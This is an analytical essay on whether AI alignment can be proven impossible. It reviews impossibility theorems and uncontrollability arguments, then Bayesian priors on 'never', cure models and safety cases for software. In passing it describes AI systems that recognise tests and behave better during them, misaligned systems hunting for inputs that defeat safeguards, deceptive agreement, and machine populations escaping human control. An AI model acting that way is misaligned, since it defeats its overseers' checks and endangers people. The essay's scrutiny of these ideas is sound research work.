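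### When "almost all" misses the cases that matter

Although no method can correctly determine whether every program halts, one can do so for nearly all programs in one standard model of a computer. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved this in 2006, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. Their method is fast, and the share of programs it can handle approaches 100% as programs get longer.

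Their machine reads and writes symbols on a tape that has a left-hand end. If its instructions are chosen at random, each step uses a new instruction until the machine returns to a state it has already been in, so until then the head is equally likely to move left or right. A head moving this way eventually reaches the end of the tape and falls off. If the program is very long, this usually happens before any state repeats. The method runs the program and waits for the head to fall off.

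So the theorem is true but useless for checking real software, because almost all random programs do nothing useful and soon run off the tape. The programs people write are a vanishing share of the total, and the method may fail on every one of them. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives a general definition of such results, in which the share of hard cases shrinks to zero, and the same warning applies to all of them. If someone announced an alignment method that worked on 99.99% of possible neural networks, it would be sensible to ask whether those networks did anything except output noise.

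Practical termination provers, which try to prove that a given program will finish, are a better comparison. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built one called Terminator to check Windows device drivers, where a routine that never finishes can freeze the computer. When the tool fails to find a proof, the programmer can investigate or rewrite the code in a form it can handle. Turing's theorem guarantees that any such tool will sometimes fail, but engineers still find them useful.

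The comparison with drivers gives reason for optimism about undecidability, but much less about alignment. Nobody has defined "this system does no serious harm" as precisely as "this routine finishes". Programmers also write drivers line by line and can change a line that causes trouble, whereas developers produce a neural network's billions of numerical settings through training, without designing them to be easy to analyse.

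### Whether *The Alignment Trap* supports its conclusions

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) makes the most sweeping mathematical claim in this literature. Yao describes alignment as resting on a logical contradiction: developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, yet teaching a system those rules would require examples that cover all of them. Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility": safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to check, too hard to learn from data, and too complex to store, and the training that makes a system capable erodes its safety.

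The contradiction depends on the word "all". A model trained to recognise cats has not seen every cat, but it is still right nearly all the time. Learning from incomplete examples gives imperfect results, which is a problem if the results must be perfect. Yao concludes at that point that *perfect* safety through machine learning is impossible.

The best mathematical results concern checking whether a system is safe. Suppose each input to a system sets *m* true-or-false variables, and the system behaves safely exactly when a given logical formula of those variables is true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>*m*</sup> inputs. Deciding whether a formula meets that condition is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

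Yao extends the result to systems with a small permitted error rate ε, but only if ε is below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. With 2<sup>*m*</sup> equally likely inputs, a single bad input produces an error rate of 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, so any ε below that still requires perfect safety.

The theorem covers only error tolerances below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of input bits, so the range it covers shrinks as systems become more complex. Yao thinks that society will demand error rates of about one in a billion, and that this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is below 2<sup>−*m*</sup> only when *m* is 29 or less, and at 29 bits a computer can try all of the roughly 537 million possible inputs. At 100 bits, the theorem covers only tolerances below about one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

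Random testing is an alternative for the one-in-a-billion standard. If a system passes three billion randomly chosen tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion. But the tests have to resemble real use. A system that could recognise a test and behave better during it would defeat this method, which is a serious problem for alignment but is unrelated to coNP-completeness.

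The claim that safe systems are infinitely rare has a simpler flaw. Yao argues that robustly safe networks take up zero volume in the space of possible networks, because a tiny change to the settings can always make a safe one unsafe. But Yao also states in the proof that the safety margin changes continuously with the settings. If a network needs a margin of 1 and has a margin of 2, a small enough change can't bring it below 1, so all the networks close to it are safe too, and together they take up more than zero volume.

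Yao's simulation supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. If such systems took up zero volume, the expected number would have been zero.

Another of Yao's theorems is meant to show that if perfect safety is impossible, so is safety with any small error rate. Its proof assumes that every system meeting the looser standard also meets the strict one, when the reverse is true. The impossibility of perfect safety therefore doesn't rule out systems with a small error rate.

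Yao also argues that training will almost never reach the safe systems. Yao assumes that the safe set is extremely thin and that training paths miss thin sets, which together amount to the conclusion. But a directed process can reach a thin set. A marble dropped into a bowl, for example, reaches the single lowest point because it rolls downhill instead of wandering at random. Training is also directed, although its target may not be safety.

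Some of Yao's points hold. For any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes them all and fails elsewhere. Learning about one-in-a-million disasters purely from experience takes on the order of a million examples, although engineers can simulate disasters, as pilots do in training. Yao is also right that good average performance offers little reassurance if a capable, misaligned system is searching for the rare input that defeats its safeguards. That is a reason to demand more of a method when misalignment is already likely, but it can't prove that alignment is impossible, because it assumes the system is misaligned.

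Despite the talk of contradiction, Yao later writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists three ways forward: limit what AI can do, accept risks that nobody can verify, or find methods that don't depend on checking behaviour. The valid theorems support this much milder conclusion.

### What agreement costs

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, includes a tolerance in his standard for alignment from the start. He introduced this approach in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and developed it in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). He models alignment as a group of people and AIs exchanging messages until they roughly agree about how well each situation meets their objectives.

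There are *N* people and AIs, *M* objectives (such as honesty or privacy), and *D* possible situations for each objective. Each person and AI estimates a score between 0 and 1 for each objective. For every objective and every pair, their estimates must end up within ε of each other with a probability above 1−δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if a person scores an action at 0.80 for harmlessness, the AI has to score it between 0.75 and 0.85, with at most a 1% chance of falling outside that range. Setting ε and δ to zero would require exact agreement every time.

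Nayebi proves that some cases need at least this much communication, whatever method people use:

> on the order of *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits

He also describes a procedure that always succeeds, after at most this many messages:

> on the order of *M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³ × *N*⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

"On the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so these formulas show how the bounds grow but not their exact values. Doubling the number of participants quadruples the lower bound, while cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. Doubling the number of participants multiplies the last term of the upper bound by 128, and halving ε multiplies that term by four.

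The upper bound has two parts, one for each stage of reaching agreement. People and AIs start with different prior beliefs, so they first have to find a common prior, which takes a number of messages proportional to *D*. Their estimates then move in steps of roughly ε and can't keep moving forever between 0 and 1, so they agree after a number of further messages that doesn't depend on *D*.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people must settle on a short list. The general lower bound supports that conclusion only if the number of values is astronomical. For a thousand objectives, a thousand participants and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 6.6 billion bits, ignoring a constant factor that the bound leaves unspecified. That is less data than a feature film.

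The number of situations, *D*, is a bigger obstacle. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, *D* is about 10<sup>30</sup> and Nayebi's procedure would never finish in practice. He proves that this dependence on *D* is unavoidable for one natural class of methods, in which participants first find a common prior in a standard way and no single message changes anyone's beliefs too much. His general lower bound doesn't contain *D*, so a faster method of another kind remains possible.

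The model deliberately makes agreement easier by assuming that participants are perfectly rational and never misreport their estimates, so real agreement could be harder to reach than the lower bound suggests. The upper bound applies only if the AI isn't deceptive, so it offers little reassurance about one that is. An AI can also agree with people about what is harmful and do it anyway. For less idealised participants, Nayebi finds that finite samples from a huge range of situations will always miss some rare, harmful ones. He recommends directing oversight at the situations where safety matters most. That leaves open the possibility of meeting a standard limited to those situations, provided people can identify them.

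*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* covers a narrower range of systems, those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. It proves that no such system can closely represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions, and remain practical to train all at once. The proof doesn't cover other training methods or rule out achieving two of the three goals. A developer could, for example, accept a cruder representation of values if the aim were to prevent a catastrophe that almost everyone opposes.

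### The broader case that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines many separate limits into one case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that nobody has shown that people can control advanced AI, and that evidence from several fields indicates they can't fully control it.

Part of his argument is a dilemma about what control means. If a passenger in a self-driving car orders it to stop on a motorway, a car that obeys literally may cause a crash. A car that pulls over somewhere safe is using its own judgement, and one that works out what the passenger would really want is making the decision for them. The more an AI protects people from their own mistakes, the less they control it. He adds a logical puzzle in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey, whatever it does.

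The puzzle rules out obedience to every conceivable order, which nobody needs. The dilemma is more substantial, since people can't have both literal obedience and protection from bad orders. But they accept such compromises all the time. For example, a passenger can choose the destination and cancel the journey without controlling how the car brakes. A similar standard for AI would be "no loss of control that people can't reverse", which the dilemma doesn't rule out.

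Yampolskiy's strongest point is that AI developers should have to show that control is possible before they build something that could kill everyone, just as engineers normally have to show that a bridge will stand. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. He also claims that any error rate above zero eventually makes failure certain, but that depends on whether the risk keeps recurring at the same rate.

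Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry rely on evolution more than on computation. They treat AGI as a self-sufficient population of machines that maintains and replaces its own parts. Those parts vary, and variants that happen to create conditions favourable to their own survival and spread become more common. Machines can operate in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures or air without oxygen, and making them already involves intense heat and toxic chemicals. Ellen and Landry conclude that selection would gradually shift the environment from what humans need towards what machines need. They argue that no built-in control system could prevent this, because it could never model and correct all the ways the machines affect the world.

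This argument would apply even to machines that started out with good aims, because it doesn't depend on any AI wanting to harm people. It is also a fair challenge to the assumption that aligning the first system is enough. But control doesn't require a model of every effect. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring and correcting the temperature, without tracking the air molecules. Machines can also copy software exactly and check the copies for errors, which removes much of the variation that selection requires. Ellen and Landry can answer that hardware, learning and surroundings would still vary. The dispute then depends on whether correction can keep pace with selection, and their argument doesn't include the rates needed to settle it.

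The human body faces a similar contest. Its cells divide and mutate, and selection favours those that multiply even when this harms the body, which is how cancer develops. Bodies can't monitor everything their cells do, yet they usually hold cancer off for decades. Elephants have far more cells than people and still get relatively little cancer, so better defences can offset the added risk of having more cells. The comparison suggests that the danger from the machines would grow over time and that people could slow it. It doesn't suggest that people could stay safe for ever, which is impossible if Ellen and Landry are right about the machines they describe.

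| Result or argument | Standard ruled out | Standard left open |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and Rice | A checker that is right about every program and always answers | A checker that sometimes gives no answer; proofs about particular programs |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | A guard that stops every harmful program and no harmless one | A guard that also stops some harmless programs; a small risk in place of none |
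| Gumbau Mezquita | An algorithm that predicts, for every program, whether an update that breaks some safe programs will preserve safety | Updates that require a proof of safety; supervision that lowers risk without certifying safety |
| Yao | An efficient check that never misses a single bad input in any system (if coNP-complete problems have no efficient solution) | Error rates that random tests can measure; designs that are easier to check |
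| *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* | Close representation of diverse values, robustness and affordability together, using human feedback | Weaker versions of any of the three; other training methods |
| Nayebi | Agreement within ε in every case for less than the minimum communication | Agreement on a short list of objectives, at a cost |
| Yampolskiy, if his argument holds | Full control, including obedience to every order | Partial control with some remaining risk |
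| Ellen and Landry, if their argument holds | Permanent safety alongside self-sufficient machines | Safety for a limited period; AI that depends on people to keep it running |

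## Deciding whether the prior needs a point mass on "never"

A forecaster who has stated a standard, and found that no theorem settles whether anyone can meet it, still has to decide whether to reserve some probability for "never". "Alignment is unsolvable" can be read as a general law that every attempt fails. Each failed attempt fits this law, just as each black raven fits the law that all ravens are black. How far a run of failures should raise the law's probability depends heavily on the form of the prior.

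### Why a smooth prior can't reach "never"

Suppose every attempt to meet the standard has the same unknown chance of success, θ, and one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. The law is then the claim that θ is exactly 0. A forecaster who has no idea what θ is might spread probability evenly between 0 and 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Under this prior, the probability that θ is below 0.1 is 10%, and the probability that it is below 0.000001 is one in a million. The probability shrinks with the range, so any single value, such as 0, has probability zero.

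No number of failures can change that, because Bayes' rule (the general formula behind the hundred-worlds example) only multiplies prior probabilities, and zero times anything is zero. After nine failures, this forecaster gives the tenth attempt a 1 in 11 chance of success and gives ten more failures in a row a 50% chance. They give a thousand more failures in a row only about a 1% chance, and they remain certain that somebody will succeed eventually.

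The philosopher C. D. Broad described a version of this problem in 1918, as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible methods, and the forecaster considers every number of working methods, from 0 to 1,000, equally likely. The prior probability that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 1,001. The prior probability that nine methods picked at random all fail is 1 in 10, because the number of working ones among the nine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Nine failures are certain if all 1,000 methods fail, so observing them raises the probability that all 1,000 fail to 1/1,001 divided by 1/10, or about 1%.

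To reach 50%, researchers would have to try half of all methods. Harold Jeffreys, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, called this result "preposterous". By the same reasoning, nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees always bear apples.

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch found a way out in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923. They gave the law itself a starting probability, which doesn't shrink however many cases the law covers. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a formula in 1932. Let *k* be the starting probability that θ is exactly 0, and spread the remaining 1 − *k* evenly over the values from 0 to 1. If the law is true, *n* failures in a row are certain. If it is false, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of θ. Bayes' rule then gives:

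> P(never, after *n* failures) = *k* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)*k* / (*nk* + 1)

If the law starts with a probability of 10%, nine failures raise it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 53%. Out of a hundred equally likely worlds, the law holds in ten, and all ten produce nine failures. Only nine of the other ninety do, so the law holds in ten of the 19 worlds that remain. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that the formula simplifies to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for a forecaster who starts at 50%, so nine failures would take them to 91%. Haldane pointed out that the probability of the law approaches 1 as failures accumulate, however small *k* was.

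So a forecaster with no lump will never come to believe the law, while one with even a tiny lump will be nearly sure of it after enough failures. How many failures that takes depends on the rest of the prior. With a uniform prior it takes very few, because in half of the solvable worlds each attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding, and those worlds almost never produce nine failures in a row.

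A forecaster might instead think that, if alignment is solvable, each attempt has between a 0 and a 1% chance of success. Nine failures would then be about 96% likely even if alignment is solvable, and they would raise the probability of "never" from 10% to only 10.4%. Anyone who quotes the 53% therefore has to defend the uniform prior as well as the lump, and a uniform prior is hard to defend for a difficult research problem.

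### The case against exact values

The main objection to point masses is that hardly anything in the world is exactly zero. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, mostly agree, and think a single exact value rarely, and perhaps never, captures a real hypothesis. Vitamin C, for example, surely has some effect on the common cold, however small. Even if talking to plants has no effect on their growth, small biases in the experiment will usually shift the measured effect away from zero.

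They defend the point mass as an approximation. People who say "no effect" usually mean an effect within some narrow range around zero, and a lump on exactly zero gives nearly the same answer if the range is narrow compared with the precision of the data. Berger and Delampady put the limit at half a standard error. (The standard error is the typical error of an estimate, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.)

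For example, suppose the length of a cold has a standard deviation of four days across patients. With 100 patients, the standard error of the average is 0.4 days, so zero can stand in for any effect of up to about two and a half hours either way. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.04 days, and zero can stand in for effects of up to about 14 minutes either way. A researcher who meant "less than two hours" must put that range into the prior explicitly with the larger sample.

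Casella and Roger Berger (1987) replied that hypotheses this precise aren't common. James Berger and Delampady also concede that there is no neutral way to set the rest of the prior. In one of their examples, half the prior is on "no effect", and 50 observations give an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, which many researchers would take as grounds to reject "no effect". The posterior for "no effect" is 52%. If the prior for the size of a real effect is ten times as wide, their formula gives 91% from the same data.

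A similar limit applies to attempts at alignment. A lump on θ = 0 gives nearly the same answer as a lump on a tiny θ, provided that θ multiplied by the number of attempts stays below about a tenth. After nine failures, "never" can therefore stand for any chance of success up to about 1% per attempt, but at 1%, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. After a thousand failures, "never" still covers chances up to about one in ten thousand, and 30,000 attempts would probably be enough. However many failures there have been, the lump may include worlds where success takes about thirty times as many attempts as people have made so far.

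Haldane's examples illustrate the difficulty. He named two laws that had some real probability of holding without exception, because very large samples had turned up no counterexample. One was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The other was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1.

Haldane submitted his paper in November 1931. Within weeks, Harold Urey and his colleagues had found deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.014. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so every glass of water had contained counterexamples. Goldbach's conjecture still has no known exception and no proof. It is either exactly true or false, and a proof could settle it, whereas counting ordinary hydrogen atoms could never show whether there were no atoms of another kind or just very few.

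A lump is easiest to justify when a known mechanism produces the exact value. Haldane's example is the plant *Primula sinensis*. It has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes about 11 times out of 12. The chance that a seedling shows a new combination of its parents' traits is then exactly 50%, and it is lower if the genes share a chromosome. Counting chromosomes therefore justifies a lump of 11/12, or 92%, on exactly 50%. If 160 out of 400 seedlings show new combinations, the lump falls to under 3%.

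Nobody has a comparable mechanism for alignment, or a set of similar problems in which a known share are impossible. A forecaster also can't use one standard probability for every claim that something will never happen, so each point mass needs its own justification. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys argued that a workable theory of inference can't give all general laws the same prior probability.

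### When a lump and a long tail look the same

A prior can also have a long tail, with a lot of probability on solutions that exist but take an enormous amount of work. Up to some amount of effort, a long tail can produce exactly the same predictions as a point mass on "never".

Let *E* be the total research effort, measured in multiples of the effort so far. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required might use a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range the same probability. Suppose Ana puts 10% on "never" and spreads the other 90% log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000. That gives 30% to a solution that takes between 1 and 10 times the effort so far, 30% to between 10 and 100 times, and 30% to between 100 and 1,000 times. Her probability that alignment is still unsolved after effort *E* is:

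> 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − log₁₀(*E*)/3) = 1 − 0.3 × log₁₀(*E*), for *E* up to 1,000

Ben gives "never" zero probability and spreads all his probability log-uniformly from 1 to about 2,154. The base-10 logarithm of 2,154 is 3.33, so his probability that alignment is still unsolved is 1 − log₁₀(*E*)/3.33, which is the same formula.

| Total effort, in multiples of the effort so far | Ana: probability of no solution yet | Ben: probability of no solution yet |
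|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 2,154 | 10% | 0% |

Up to an effort of 1,000, Ana and Ben would accept the same bets about when a solution will arrive. If a hundredfold effort fails, Ana's probability of "never" rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Ben then also gives 25% to a solution that takes an effort of more than 1,000.

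If the effort reaches 1,000 without success, Ana becomes certain that alignment is impossible, while Ben becomes certain that a solution will arrive before the effort has much more than doubled. Given the same evidence, she would abandon the research and he would double the budget. Both are far too confident because each assumed a sharp upper limit on how much work a solvable problem can take.

Ben could also have spread his last 10% between 1,000 and a trillion without changing the curve below 1,000. We can learn from failed effort how much probability lies beyond the effort already made, but not how that probability is split between "later" and "never".

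### Cure models and sufficient follow-up

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. Some cancer patients would relapse if doctors followed them for long enough, while others never will. A cure model gives the probability that a patient has not relapsed by time *t*:

> *S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *S*₀(*t*)

Here *p* is the cured fraction, and *S*₀(*t*) is the probability that an uncured patient hasn't relapsed by time *t*. As time passes, *S*₀ falls to zero and the curve levels off at *p*. Ana's prior has the same form, but the event is somebody finding a method rather than a patient relapsing, and *p* = 10% is the probability that nobody ever finds one.

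In the 1990s the statisticians Maller and Zhou worked out when such data can reveal *p*. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that the study has to last at least as long as the slowest uncured patient could take to relapse, a condition called sufficient follow-up. Suppose a trial lasts five years, nobody relapses after the third year, and 40% of the patients are still well at the end. If this cancer never returns after five years, 40% is a fair estimate of the cured fraction. If it sometimes returns in the ninth year, 40% is too high, because some of those patients will relapse later.

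Researchers often take a long flat stretch at the end of the curve as a sign that follow-up was sufficient. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye is often ambiguous and can lead to overestimates of the cured fraction. Maller and Zhou's tests use the gap between the last observed relapse and the end of the longest observation, since a long gap suggests the relapses are over. In the simulations in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), their 1996 test wrongly indicated sufficient follow-up more often than its stated error rate, especially with longer follow-up. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) describes several replacements, including one that reverses the burden of proof by assuming follow-up was sufficient until the data count against it.

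A forecaster of alignment has much less to go on than these researchers. A trial has many patients, so researchers can watch the curve level off, but alignment has only one history and no success in it. Ana's curve came from her assumptions, not from data. Doctors also know something about how late a particular cancer can return, whereas nobody knows how long a solvable research problem can take. Fermat's last theorem went without a proof for more than 350 years. Without an independent limit, no amount of failed effort counts as sufficient follow-up. Ana could become certain only because she assumed a limit of 1,000.

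Vernon Farewell, a statistician who helped develop cure models, warned in 1986 against using them without strong scientific grounds for believing that a cured group exists. A forecaster should apply the same caution to putting a point mass on "never".

*Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013) proves that in one family of cure models, researchers can estimate which characteristics make a cure more likely even when the study was too short to estimate the cured fraction. This requires that different characteristics affect the chance of a cure and the timing of a relapse. Similarly, alignment researchers might learn from their record which approaches work better than others long before they could learn whether any will ever be good enough.

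### Possibly perfect software

The closest precedent in engineering is a proposal by safety experts to put a probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. In the early 1990s, one of them helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two parts, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main part ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they were faultless, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in a thousand occasions when the reactor needed to shut down. The backup used hard-wired circuits simple enough that someone might plausibly have claimed its design had no faults.

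Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component like this backup "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. Regulators might reasonably refuse to accept perfection as a certainty, so Littlewood and Rushby assign it a probability. Mathematically, this is like assigning a probability to "every attempt at alignment will fail", since both put a lump of probability on a rate of zero, for failures of the backup and for successes at alignment.

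The point mass makes a backup much easier to assess. If two complex systems each fail on one demand in a thousand, engineers can't conclude that both will fail only once in a million, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A perfect backup handles every demand, so the whole system can fail only if the main part fails *and* the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that multiplying the probability that the main part fails by the probability that the backup is imperfect gives an upper limit on the chance that the whole system fails, provided the assessor knows both. If these are one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the limit is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that would affect both parts, such as a wrong requirement.

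The lump also allows predictions over very long periods. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Software that fails once in ten million flights would still have a 30% chance of failing at least once, and even that failure rate may be too low to demonstrate by testing. But if there is a 90% probability that the software contains no dangerous fault, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail dangerously, however many flights it makes. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of *n* flights without a failure as:

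> *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This formula is a cure model for software, where *p* is the probability that the software is faultless and *q* is its chance of failing on each flight if it isn't.

Bertolino and Strigini think the point mass also fits how practitioners reason. In their experience, people who approve life-critical software see an extra check as making it more likely that the software has no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering an estimated failure rate. Rushby and colleagues proposed testing whether certifiers could put numbers on this belief, for example by asking how many of 100 systems that had passed a particular check would ever fail because of the kind of flaw the check was meant to catch.

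The obvious objection is that nobody can demonstrate perfection with certainty. Even very rigorously checked programs often turn out to contain bugs, and a mathematical proof covers a description of the program, while the real machine may behave differently. Littlewood and Rushby admit that people have no experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they themselves have little idea what values assessors would give.

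A single failure reduces a point mass on "faultless" to zero. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) answer the objection that this makes the point mass fragile. They regard it as a strength, since engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail do normally withdraw it and look for the fault. Similarly, one alignment method that met the standard would reduce the probability of "never" to zero. Such a method would be harder to recognise than a software failure, though, because no single demonstration can establish that a risk will stay below 1% for ten years.

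They also warn against using a uniform prior for the case where faults exist, because it makes the assessor very confident after only a few successes that there are no faults. The prior looks cautious because it implies that faulty software fails on half of all demands on average, but software that bad would fail almost at once. The same effect raised the probability of "never" from 10% to 53% after nine failed attempts.

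Strigini and Povyakalo keep the point mass and look for the least favourable way to spread the rest of the prior. Suppose the prior probability that a car's control system has no faults is 50%, and a fleet of those cars runs for a year without a failure. The chance of another such year is then above 80%, however the rest of the prior is spread. The same calculation applies to a forecaster who gives a 10% prior probability to alignment being unsolvable. If every attempt has the same chance of success, then after any run of failures the forecaster must give at least a 48% chance to another run of the same length, however they spread the other 90%.

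In a later paper from the same research group, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) moved away from exact perfection. They point out that a long run without failures could mean that a program is perfect or that its failure rate is extremely small. With the least favourable prior, even an infinite run of successes would not raise the probability of perfection.

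They replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail during its lifetime. For a reactor that needs to shut down about twice a year for 50 years, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per demand gives a 99% chance of no failures. This is Berger and Delampady's narrow range around zero again, but here the system's lifetime determines how narrow the range has to be.

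### Which claims deserve a lump

Forecasters can make the same distinction when they say "never". A point mass suits a claim that someone could in principle prove, as with Goldbach's conjecture, because a proof would hold regardless of budget or time. One such claim is that no method can keep the risk from a specified class of AI systems below a specified level. Known theorems establish this kind of claim only for much stricter standards than most forecasters have in mind. The size of the point mass should therefore be the probability that the claim is true for the standard the forecaster has set.

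If "never" means that alignment is beyond any effort people could make, its probability belongs in a tail. This reading is the counterpart of quasi-perfection, and the forecaster should say where "beyond any effort" begins. For example, someone might give 10% to "no solution within 1,000 times the effort so far", with 2 points for impossibility and 8 for more distant solutions. If they share Ana's prior for everything short of that and a hundredfold effort fails, the 10% becomes 25%, with 5 points for impossibility and 20 for distant solutions. The ratio stays at one to four because failure up to that point was certain in both cases. Only another kind of evidence could change it, such as an impossibility proof that covers the chosen standard or a convincing argument that a method must exist.

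Since people will disagree about that ratio, a forecaster should report the result for both extremes. If the whole 10% is in the lump, a failed hundredfold effort gives a 25% probability that alignment is impossible. If the whole 10% is in the tail, the same failure gives a 0% probability that alignment is impossible and a 25% probability that it is out of reach. Someone deciding whether to rely on a solution arriving within 1,000 times today's effort can use the 25% in either case. Someone who wants to abandon the research on the grounds that no solution exists has to put probability in the lump, and has to justify that with something other than the failures.

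## Modelling alignment that works up to a capability level

Counting only failed attempts leaves out developers' success in making successive generations of AI systems behave tolerably well. A forecaster can use that record by asking how capable a system can become before alignment methods stop working on it.

A method's ceiling is the highest capability at which it still meets the chosen standard. Nobody knows where the ceiling is, so a forecaster needs a probability that the method works at each capability level. For example, someone might give a 95% chance that the methods of 2035 will work on systems as capable as a good human researcher, 60% on systems somewhat better than the best humans at everything, and 25% on systems that outclass all of humanity put together. This person's probability that alignment is unsolvable is 5%, 40% or 75%, depending on which systems the standard covers.

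These figures are for one year's methods, and later methods may have a higher ceiling. The claim that alignment can *never* be solved at some level means that no method's ceiling will ever reach that level.

### Carlsmith's safety range

Carlsmith's safety range is a ceiling of this kind for one developer at one time. In the third essay of his series on solving the alignment problem, he compares it with the developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. If the frontier is at 40 on some scale of capability and the range extends to 55, the developer can safely go 15 points further before it has to extend the range or stop.

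Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether this works. Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that developers can reach safely, risk evaluation shows where that range ends, and capability restraint keeps developers from going past it. He compares the three to what explorers would need in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime: a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the patience to wait until the way is clear.

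He also separates how hard the problem is, which people don't control, from how competently they respond. The overall chance of failure is the average of the chances of failing at each level of difficulty, weighted by how likely each level is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, with a 2% risk of failure; a 50% chance that it is hard, with a 30% risk; and a 20% chance that it is extremely hard, with a 90% risk. The total is about 34%, and 15 percentage points of that come from the middle case, where success was quite possible. A short safety range could therefore mean that the problem is very hard or that people have done too little work on it.

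Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists what it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, so the real task is to avoid unsafe combinations of capabilities rather than to stay below a single capability level. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't carry out a plan may be safer than a weaker all-rounder. His scale also includes what people allow a system to do, so the same model counts as more powerful once it has a bank account and an internet connection. A forecaster who gives one number for the ceiling should say which abilities and permissions they are assuming.

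Each developer also has its own capability frontier and its own range of capability levels where its alignment methods work. If two careful developers stay well inside their ranges and a third goes past its own, the world still faces the third developer's system. Fear of falling behind can push all three to take more risk. The capability level up to which the world is safe may therefore depend on the least careful developer, even if the best available methods work at much higher levels.

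Finally, safety is a matter of probability. Carlsmith thinks the model works for whatever level of risk people choose to accept, so a developer's safe range depends on that level. The range may extend to much more capable systems if the acceptable risk is 10% than if it is 1%. He makes no claim about where the range actually ends, and notes that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might draw no limit at all.

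### Different ceilings for people and for a superintelligence

The ceiling also depends on who is doing the aligning. A forum post, *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult*, starts from the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would have an alignment problem too. To control many distant parts of the world in detail, it might have to delegate work to other intelligent agents and ensure they pursued its goals. If alignment is impossible, the superintelligence's power is limited, but if alignment is merely too hard for people, the superintelligence may solve it and become more powerful.

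One reader asked whether the post assumed that alignment was all or nothing, and suggested a spectrum of "alignment tech" in which better methods let their owner safely delegate to more powerful systems. The author replied by defining two limits. *C*<sub>H</sub> is the complexity of the most advanced agents humans can align, and *C*<sub>S</sub> is the complexity of the most advanced agents a superintelligence can align. The author expects the danger to people to rise steeply if *C*<sub>H</sub> is just below the complexity of the first AGI, but expects the superintelligence's own power to change smoothly with *C*<sub>S</sub>.

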